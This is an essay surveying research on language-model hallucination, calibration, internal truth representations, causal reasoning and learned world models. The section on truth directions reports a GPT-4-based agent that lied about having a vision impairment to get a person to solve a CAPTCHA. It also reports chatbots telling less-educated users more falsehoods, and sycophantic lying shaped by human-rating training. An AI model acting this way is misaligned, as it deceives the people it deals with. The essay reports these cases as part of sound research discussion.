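Later training could teach that departure, since developers can reward a model for saying "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers mostly reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 10% chance of being right should therefore guess, because a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

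They propose telling the model in advance that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, that a correct answer earns one point and that a wrong one costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues' text gives it as 2, which doesn't match their formula and would put the break-even point at two-thirds.) The average scores are then:

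| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong marking | Penalty of 3 for errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The way a test is marked can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test of short factual questions that counts correct answers, incorrect answers and unattempted questions separately. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on this test o4-mini gets 24% right and 75% wrong and declines to answer 1%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 22% right and 26% wrong and declines 52%. The older model is slightly ahead on accuracy alone. But if a correct answer earned 1 point, an error lost 3 and declining scored 0, the older model would average −2.01 points per question and the newer one −0.56.

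The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what a test-taker should do to get the best score. Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of today's hallucination comes from developers chasing benchmark scores, and OpenAI says in its own summary that evaluations don't directly cause hallucination. The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose also requires a model to answer more questions when the stated threshold is low and fewer when it is high, which a model that has only learned to say "I don't know" often wouldn't do. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the paper, Vempala (2026) calls tests with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations.

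### Error rates in 2026

Recent hallucination figures vary widely between models. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined to answer. A model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right and the other 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. One that gets 10 right and 9 wrong and declines the other 81 has a rate of 10%. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer, not how often it lacks the right answer.

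*Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, listed rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 48% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 36% for its Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 were only four points apart on Artificial Analysis's general ability index, so general ability doesn't explain the gap between their rates. Training in when to abstain probably explains a good part of it.

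By November the top models were doing much better. Voss reports a rate of 4.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an updated version of the benchmark, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the updated version calculates the rate in the same way, a model with that rate that got 45% right would give wrong answers to about 2.3% of all the questions. Benchmark questions aren't a random sample of what people ask, so this figure isn't an estimate of the error rate in everyday use.

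Models still get some easy questions wrong. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models answer easy questions correctly on every attempt. The best score was 92.4%. Being right every time is a demanding standard for a system that draws its tokens at random. A model with a 99% chance of answering correctly on each attempt has only about a 37% chance of answering correctly a hundred times in a row.

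### Whether models can tell when they are right

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested early Anthropic models of up to 52 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, so answers to which they gave an 80% probability were right about 80% of the time. Calibration improved with size. By contrast, a Magic 8 ball's confident replies are no more likely to be right than its hesitant ones, because its replies have nothing to do with the question.

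The models were also well calibrated, in this format, on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular mistakes. This is some evidence against the objection that they were only predicting what people would say, and that what people say is usually true.

Kadavath and colleagues also had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Accuracy rose when the researchers kept only the answers with an estimate above 50%. Larger models were better at judging their answers, and models judged an answer better after seeing several of their own attempts. The researchers also trained models to estimate whether they could answer a question before producing any answer. Models trained this way on trivia could partly predict which mathematics and coding problems they would get right, but their probabilities on these new subjects were poorly calibrated.

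Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" also made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse. Calibration is a weak requirement, too. A forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Later training can also make calibration worse. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

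### Truth directions inside the network

Researchers also test whether a model tracks truth by examining its activations, the numbers the network calculates as it processes text. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using only those numbers. If a weighted sum of the activations is enough to separate the two, they say the network has a "truth direction".

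Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction in the activations of Meta's LLaMA-2 models that separates true statements from false ones, using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They computed the direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Directions computed from one set of statements often worked on statements about other subjects, especially in larger models.

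Such a probe might detect likely text rather than true text. For plain statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the logarithm of the probability that the largest model gave the statement was 0.85. With the word "not" added, the correlation was −0.63, and for negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words it was −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country. A probe that still works on these negated statements must be detecting more than probability.

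Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model used this information. They gave it a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the unlabelled statement that Chicago is in Canada. They ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, then copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time, to see which ones pushed the answer towards TRUE. Activations at the city's name had an effect, as expected, but so did a group at the end of the statement, including the full stop. By editing activations, they could make models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than a successful probe, which might detect information that the model never uses.

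*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses a small theoretical model to offer an explanation of why training on prediction could teach a network to separate true statements from false ones. A text that gets one fact right will probably get the next one right too, so a predictor that has detected a true statement can put more probability on the correct continuation. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a simple network that sharpens its predictions this way also separates true statements from false ones along a line. Training similarly pushes a real model to distinguish an encyclopaedia from a forum full of crank theories, because different sentences are likely to come next in each.

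Researchers disagree about how general the truth direction is. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalise well, but Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found important exceptions in four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. In one model with 32 layers, a probe for plain statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4. In layers 4 to 10, however, it marked almost all true negated statements as false and almost all false ones as true. It had evidently learned something like whether the city and country go together, as Paris and France do. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation correctly.

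The probes did worse when a statement required several steps to check. For example, one task stated how many cities on a list of five were in Germany, and another gave the result of a calculation with three operations. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for the recall of facts. This limits what the probes show, but the models were small and had to judge each statement without writing out any steps. People also find it hard to judge a statement such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 without working through it.

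### Luck and indifference

Bender's claim is false if taken literally. A Magic 8 ball is right only by chance, as is a guess at a birthday, which succeeds about once in 365 attempts. A language model gets Einstein's birthday right because many accurate texts gave the date and training adjusted the network to reproduce it. If those texts had given another date, the model would give that date instead. In the LLaMA-2 experiments, changing activations that distinguish true statements from false ones also changed the model's answer.

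Bender has a better point about the reader's position. The Student Life reports her contrast between a search engine, which directs people to sources they can assess, and a model's text, which has no identifiable source. Someone who gets a single fluent answer often can't tell whether it concerns a widely recorded fact, like Einstein's birthday, or an obscure one, like Kalai's. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval, where a system looks up documents before it answers, reduced hallucinations. Bender therefore goes too far in dismissing retrieval because "paper mache of good data is still paper mache". Kalai and colleagues agree that it is no cure, since grading answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

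The pretraining loss rewards likely text whether or not it is true, as critics charge, but a process that doesn't select for truth can still produce something that tracks it. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, not animals that see accurately, and it produced the eagle's eye because accurate sight helps. Right-or-wrong marking does reward true answers over false ones, but it gives a false answer the same score as an honest "I don't know".

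Hicks and his co-authors could fairly respond that tracking the truth isn't the same as caring about it. A con man may know the facts and still say whatever suits him. So besides finding a truth direction in a model, we need to know how far it controls what the model says. Marks and Tegmark's edits show that it can control the model's answers when the task is to label statements as true or false. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a general truth direction was good for detecting falsehoods across many subjects but poor for changing what models say. Directions specific to one subject worked better for that.

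A model does sometimes state something false when it has the correct information. Marks and Tegmark describe a GPT-4-based agent that needed a person's help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. It wrote in its private notes that it shouldn't reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then claimed to have a vision impairment. They also cite a finding that chatbots state more falsehoods to users whose biographies suggest less education. However, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not* (2026) concludes that such gaps are uncommon.

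Developers therefore have to train a model to report the truth as well as to represent it, and some training methods do this better than others. Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers rewards the truth directly, but training on human ratings rewards whatever raters find convincing or pleasant, which can include flattering falsehoods. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that training after pretraining made the internal pattern for sycophantic lying, or telling users what they want to hear, more distinct from the patterns for other kinds of truth and falsehood. A monitor trained to recognise false statements about cities could therefore miss a model's false praise for a bad business plan.

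## Whether causes can be learned from passive data

Knowing what usually happens is different from knowing what would happen if somebody intervened. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, but holding the needle up won't prevent the storm. The mimicry objection is that a language model trained on other people's records can learn only what usually happens.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, developed much of the modern mathematics of causation and gave this claim its best-known form. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he argued that no learning machine of the time could answer questions about new interventions, such as what would happen if a government banned cigarettes.

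### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels:

1. Association is about what one observation indicates about another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x.
2. Intervention is about what happens when someone sets a variable from outside, as when a shop doubles a price. The notation is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if we make x happen.
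3. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened otherwise. Someone whose headache has gone may wonder whether the aspirin stopped it. The notation is P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ happened in fact.

On this account, a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one to answer. A shop's sales records aren't enough to predict what will happen if it doubles the price, because earlier price rises may have happened in different market conditions.

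Pearl put deep learning at the first level, "side by side with textbook curve-fitting exercises". Fitting a curve means adjusting a formula until it passes close to a set of recorded points, and a neural network does this with a very flexible formula. Pearl attributed the limit to the data rather than the network, arguing that a system stays at the first level if it only optimises some property of the data it observed, whatever that property is.

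### A treatment that appears to do harm

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them severe cases and half mild. Doctors treated 80% of the severe cases but only 20% of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| All | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 300 (60%) |

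Treated patients recovered less often than untreated ones, 50% against 60%. A system that predicts recovery from treatment alone would therefore be right to give treated patients a lower chance. But the treatment helps both the very ill and the less ill. It looks harmful because most of the people who got it were very ill.

To find out what would happen if doctors treated everyone, we need to weight the two groups by their share of all patients, not their share of the treated. With x for treatment, y for recovery and z for severity, Pearl's formula for this situation is:

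P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values of z

Treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%, and treating no one gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 70% = 45%. So the treatment raises recovery by 20 points, although the raw comparison shows a 10-point drop.

The formula is right only if severity came first and influenced the doctors' decisions. Suppose instead that doctors chose patients by tossing a coin, and that "severe" records a complication that appeared afterwards, often because of the treatment. Every number in the table could be the same, but the raw comparison would now be correct, and treating everyone would lower recovery from 60% to 50%. We can't tell from the table which story is true. Pearl (2022) separates finding the right formula from calculating its value, and says that machine learning excels at the calculation but is "almost helpless" at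 finding the formula.

Even a perfect experiment can't answer some counterfactual questions. Among the mild patients, 70% recover without treatment and 90% with it. The treatment might save 20% of them and harm nobody, or it might save 30% and harm 10%. A trial would give the same two recovery rates in either case, and we can't find out which is true by checking individual patients, because we never see the same patient both treated and untreated.

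### What the causal hierarchy theorem covers

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that this problem is general. They describe the world with a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each observed variable from other variables and unobserved outside factors, together with probabilities for those factors. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that, for almost any such model, some other model has the same answer to every question at one of the three levels but a different answer to some question at the next.

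"Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being an exception. Exceptions exist between the second and third levels. For example, if a variable copies the result of a coin toss, experiments settle every counterfactual. There are no exceptions between the first and second levels, so observations alone never settle all the facts about interventions, even with more data or computing power.

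Observations can still answer some causal questions, given the right assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues say the theorem isn't a general impossibility result, and much of their field studies which assumptions make such answers possible. In the hospital example, the 65% and 45% figures are justified if we know that severity came before treatment and that nothing else influenced both treatment and recovery.

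The theorem also concerns data about the variables themselves, such as the hospital's records. A language model's data may include those records, but it also includes sentences like "doctors gave the drug to the sickest patients first", which supply the missing assumption.

Pearl came to accept this point. In the interview *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked him whether AI was still confined to the first level. Pearl said it no longer was, because "text may contain information on levels two and three". He had asked ChatGPT about a firing squad in which either of two soldiers' shots would kill the prisoner. After some prompting, it correctly answered that the prisoner would still have died if the first soldier had not fired.

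He still thought ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and expected it to need prompting from scratch on an inoculation problem with the same structure. He put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths", because a system trained that way couldn't predict the effect of an action it hadn't tried.

### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call the presence of causal facts in text a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem, but they don't think that using it amounts to causal understanding. For example, a scientist can learn from measurements taken in many places that temperature falls with altitude, while a language model can get the same fact from Wikipedia. They argue that understanding means learning it from the measurements, which a model that reads the article hasn't done.

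Zečević and colleagues also use the example of the finding that countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head. A likely explanation is that wealth increases both. If the training text includes this explanation, a model can learn to associate questions about winning prizes by eating chocolate with the answer "no", just as it learns any other association between pieces of text. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the causal fact was in its training data and the right answer was also the one that best reduced its training error.

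Zečević and colleagues concede that proving this would require tracing the facts to the training data, which they think is infeasible or close to it. Their experiments instead tested whether models gave the right answers. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?", GPT-3 got 45% right, or 100% when the prompt included a few worked examples. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly without examples, but the researchers suspect that its training data included an earlier version of their paper.

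That suspicion is reasonable, but another of their results is hard to reconcile with the conjecture. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains among invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, whose effects no encyclopaedia describes. Perhaps the relevant "fact" is the general rule that causes form chains, which GPT-4 could have learned from text. But if general rules count as facts, the conjecture allows a model to do much more than repeat what it has read, because it can apply those rules to cases nobody has described.

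The contrast between measuring and reading also applies to people. Most people learned how temperature changes with altitude from a teacher or a book and have never measured it themselves. It would be odd to conclude from this alone that they don't understand it. A better test of understanding is what they can do with the knowledge, such as working out what to pack for a mountain they've never visited.

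### Learning to experiment by watching experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that passive data can be interventional as well as observational. When a scientist runs an experiment and publishes the results, anyone who reads them is learning passively from an intervention. The web contains many such reports, including scientific papers and programmers' accounts of how they tracked down a bug.

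Lampinen and colleagues tested how much a system could learn passively from such material. They built small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. In each world, an expert program first set every variable in turn and observed the effects, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. They trained a network only to imitate the expert's recorded actions.

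In the training worlds, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The network then acted for itself in worlds where D was the main influence on E, with the goal of maximising E. It did nearly as well as possible. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than those of four simpler strategies, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In a further experiment with ten variables, it followed cues about which five were relevant and experimented correctly on combinations it had never seen tested.

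The network had evidently learned a procedure for finding causes, not just a list of them. This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because the network ran its own experiments in the new worlds, which gave it second-level data. It couldn't do the task when it could only observe those worlds.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had only been pretrained. It played a text game in which objects differed in colour, shape and texture, but only one of these features determined the reward. The model could change an object's features to find out which one mattered. The prompt included four example games, in which the answer was always one of the same two features. Chinchilla could then identify the third feature when it determined the reward in a new game, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

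These worlds were tiny, with no feedback loops and few possible experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues had selected the example games that worked best. Their results still refute the strong claim that a system trained only to imitate can't learn how to discover a new cause, though they don't suggest that passive learning is as good as active learning. Unlike their network, a chatbot without tools can't run experiments, only reason about them. An agent that can run code or operate equipment can do both.

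### Causal reasoning tests from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested whether language models could identify which of several things cause others, answer counterfactual questions and judge what caused a particular event, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Models did very well on some existing benchmarks for these tasks. But a model can often answer questions about familiar subjects from memory, so a high score may reflect causal knowledge rather than an ability to reason about causes.

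In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Jin, Liu and colleagues tried to remove that help with a benchmark called Corr2Cause. Each of its more than 200,000 items describes correlations among abstract variables and asks whether a causal claim follows. Suppose A and B are unrelated, but each is correlated with C. If there are no hidden causes and no effects that happen to cancel out, C must be an effect of both. All seventeen models they tested scored close to chance. Further training on such items raised the models' scores, but the improvement mostly vanished when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

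A year later, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, got better results from five models without retraining them. They split each problem into the steps of a standard algorithm for finding causes, asked about one step at a time and included each answer in the next question. The gains persisted after renaming and rewording. This suggests that the earlier failure was partly a failure to organise the steps, although here people had supplied the method.

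CLadder, another benchmark from 2023, has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes the causal relationships and gives the relevant probabilities, so the model should be able to calculate the answer. A program generates the questions, which lets researchers produce new ones that no model has seen.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 CLadder questions and gave them to old and new models. They also trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, using only surface features such as the length of the question, certain words, and the order and size of a few of the probabilities. The last column below covers questions about what would have happened in cases where fixed rules determine the outcome, like Pearl's firing squad.

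| System | All questions | Fixed-rule counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5, answering directly | 81.4% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% |

The forest's overall score shows a weakness in the benchmark. In one group of questions, the right answer depends only on whether the wording is "does affect" or "does not affect". In another, comparing the first two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer. CLadder has been public since 2023, so newer models may have learned such patterns in training.

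Clarke and colleagues then removed information that a proper calculation needs. Deleting the background conditions and the description of the causal relationships lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When some or all of the probabilities were removed, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

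The evidence is more mixed than Clarke and colleagues' conclusion that the models are most likely using shortcuts. Without the causal description, a model can often guess it from the subject, as most readers would guess that severity came before treatment in the hospital example. So a small drop doesn't show that the model ignored the description when it had it. The forest also scored no better than chance on the fixed-rule counterfactuals, where GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94%, so GPT-5.5 must have used something that the forest's features missed. That could be reasoning, but it could also be a subtler pattern, since small language models that Clarke and colleagues trained on 16,000 CLadder examples all exceeded 94% overall.

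Their results on CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactuals with abstract variable names, are harder to interpret. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%, while the forest scored 79.1%. The models' success on CLadder may not carry over to this test. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol perform very differently on most tests, so the fact that both score near chance here suggests that the questions, or the instruction to answer in one word, may be part of the problem.

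*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) looks at the more specific mistake of answering a question about an intervention as if it were about an association. Someone who made this mistake in the hospital example would advise against the treatment because treated patients recovered less often. On CLadder and a second benchmark, more capable models made the mistake less often. Better causal reasoning would explain this trend, though on CLadder shortcuts could explain it too.

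### What an agent must know to cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions when its surroundings change. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best possible one. Their main theorem is that if regret stays small under a large enough set of changes, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever affects its score. The model is exact when regret is zero, and when regret is small, the model's errors are at most proportional to it.

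The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the points where the agent changes its decision. Imagine an agent that should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. We tell the agent that someone will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is r, the total chance is q + (1 − q)r. Suppose the agent starts carrying the umbrella when q reaches 0.375. Then 0.375 + 0.625r = 0.5, so the agent acts as if r is 0.2. Now we tell the agent that someone has also forced the barometer's needle down. If it still switches at 0.375, it treats the needle as having no effect on rain. If forcing down the air pressure does move the switching point, it treats pressure as a cause. With enough questions like these, we could work out the whole causal model.

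The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the world that determine its score, as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. This covers prediction and classification but not most work by agents that act over many steps.
- The best decision depends on how the surroundings behave, so no single choice is always right.
- The agent copes with every "local" change to every variable that matters, including variables it can't observe. A local change fixes or shifts a variable without reference to any other. The agent may know what has changed but can't retrain.
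- The environment isn't one of a few finely balanced cases in which a cause has no effect on the expected score.

Richens and Everitt expect that the first assumption could be relaxed, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue many goals. Both theorems concern what can be inferred from an agent's behaviour. They hold however the agent was built or trained, and don't require a causal diagram to be stored in the program.

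This undercuts the idea that a system could be fully robust while knowing only associations. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment. To judge these patients' risks without relearning the job, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to do this.

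But the theorem doesn't show that any language model is robust enough for its conclusion to apply. Training can't produce such an agent if the data don't determine the causal structure, as in the hospital's table. A model whose answer depends on the "hard" in "hard-working" is far less robust than the theorem requires. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned some but not all of the causal relationships, and that is probably the best guess about current language models.

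## What sequence predictors represent inside

Richens and Everitt's theorem is about what an outsider could infer from an agent's choices. Researchers can also look inside a network for a world model, a representation of how a situation is arranged and how it changes. They mostly use the two methods that Marks and Tegmark used to study how models represent truth: they use probes to read information from the activations, and they edit the activations to see whether the output changes to match.

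A probe can detect information that the network never uses, and a powerful one might also compute the information itself. For example, a large enough classifier could learn to work out a chess position from the list of moves alone. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

### A board recovered from lists of moves

The best-known experiments use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

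In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with one token per square. The network's input did not specify that the squares formed a grid, that there were two colours or that discs could flip. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

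Memorisation can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves. Li and colleagues trained another network without the games that began with one particular move, which make up a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. The best probe, a small neural network, got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Simpler probes, which only took weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time.

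To test whether Othello-GPT used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a disc, say a white one on E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as black. They repeated the edit at several layers, because later layers partly restored the original colour. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where the predictions can't have come from memorising what usually came next in the training games.

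Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the simpler probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while Othello-GPT represents them as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. This makes sense, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. With these labels, a weighted sum of the activations correctly identified the state of 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for black and white. Editing also became easier, since the researchers only had to add a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer to turn one of "your" discs into one of "mine". This left an average of 0.10 errors.

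A probe might score well by detecting which squares have discs and who placed them, without tracking flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by comparing the probe with a baseline board on which no disc ever flips. The weighted-sum probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the network tracks nearly all the flips.

But Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board first appeared. They suggest that it also has simpler rules for the endgame, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

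### Directions through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that making legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. It gives the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the grid, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

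Their main experiment used routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as north or south-east. They trained networks on the shortest routes, on "noisy" versions slightly altered to imitate traffic, or on random walks. The network trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

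Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated two routes to the same intersection as equivalent. Two taxis at the same corner with the same destination can take the same onward routes, however they got there. The networks often allowed an onward route after one approach but not after the other. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the networks' chosen turns with other legal ones.

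| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Same onward routes allowed | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 74% |

When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the directions from the network trained on random walks, it included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors didn't seem to explain this, because when they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

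Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same random-walk network and found a good map inside. They could identify the current intersection from the activations almost perfectly. They also edited the network's internal location to a corner next to the destination. For most intersections, the network's next turn then led to the destination in at least one test case. Finally, they activated the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a legal turn and checked which intersection became more active. It was the correct one for 77% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93%.

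The network has a separate "goal compass", a pattern that represents the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

The network makes navigation errors because it has to represent thousands of intersections with only 1,600 activations at each layer, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. If the signal for the true location weakens, a similar pattern can become stronger, and the network then outputs a turn that is legal at that other intersection but may not be at the true one. Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

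The tests that made the map look incoherent also took the network far from its training conditions. Destinations were typically nine moves from the start in training, but 32 in the test that produced the strange map. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same place, including 94 that failed the test of equivalence. In every pair, the activations encoded the correct intersection for both routes. Strengthening the location signal or eliminating the interference removed much of the network's tendency to make illegal turns.

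This is a strong reply to the claim that the network's map is incoherent, though it mostly concerns the random-walk network, which was already the best at handling detours. The networks trained on shortest routes failed badly when only 1% of their turns were replaced. Even for the random-walk network, Beckmann and colleagues explain the failures but don't show that they are unimportant, because a network with an accurate map will still produce wrong routes if it loses track of its position.

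### Orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

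They tested it by giving it a small amount of new training on a different task. A learner that already represents masses, distances and velocities should find it easy to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as:

F = G m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The network's force predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas. None was Newton's, and some didn't involve distance. When a comparison system received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered the right law every time.

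The experiment shows that nearly perfect prediction doesn't require a usable representation of force, because an ellipse is enough to predict where a planet will go next. The strange formulas don't show that the network had five laws of gravity stored inside it, since a program that searches for a formula will find one even for a set of bad predictions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. Each coordinate was split into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so at the start of training the network's representations of neighbouring positions were no more alike than those of distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. When they tried to read the positions back from the network's representations of these tokens, a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. With distances this distorted,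 the network had little chance of finding a law that depends on them.

Their solution was to use ordinary numbers for the coordinates, add noise during training to keep small errors from building up, and limit how many past positions the network could see. The last change determined what it learned. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (GM r(t)/|r(t)|³) Δt²

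In this formula, r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun, and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's current motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. A network that is given only the two most recent positions needs something like the gravity term to predict the next one. If it is given a long stretch of the orbit, it can fit an ellipse and follow the curve. Networks given long histories did represent ellipses, and networks given short histories represented forces.

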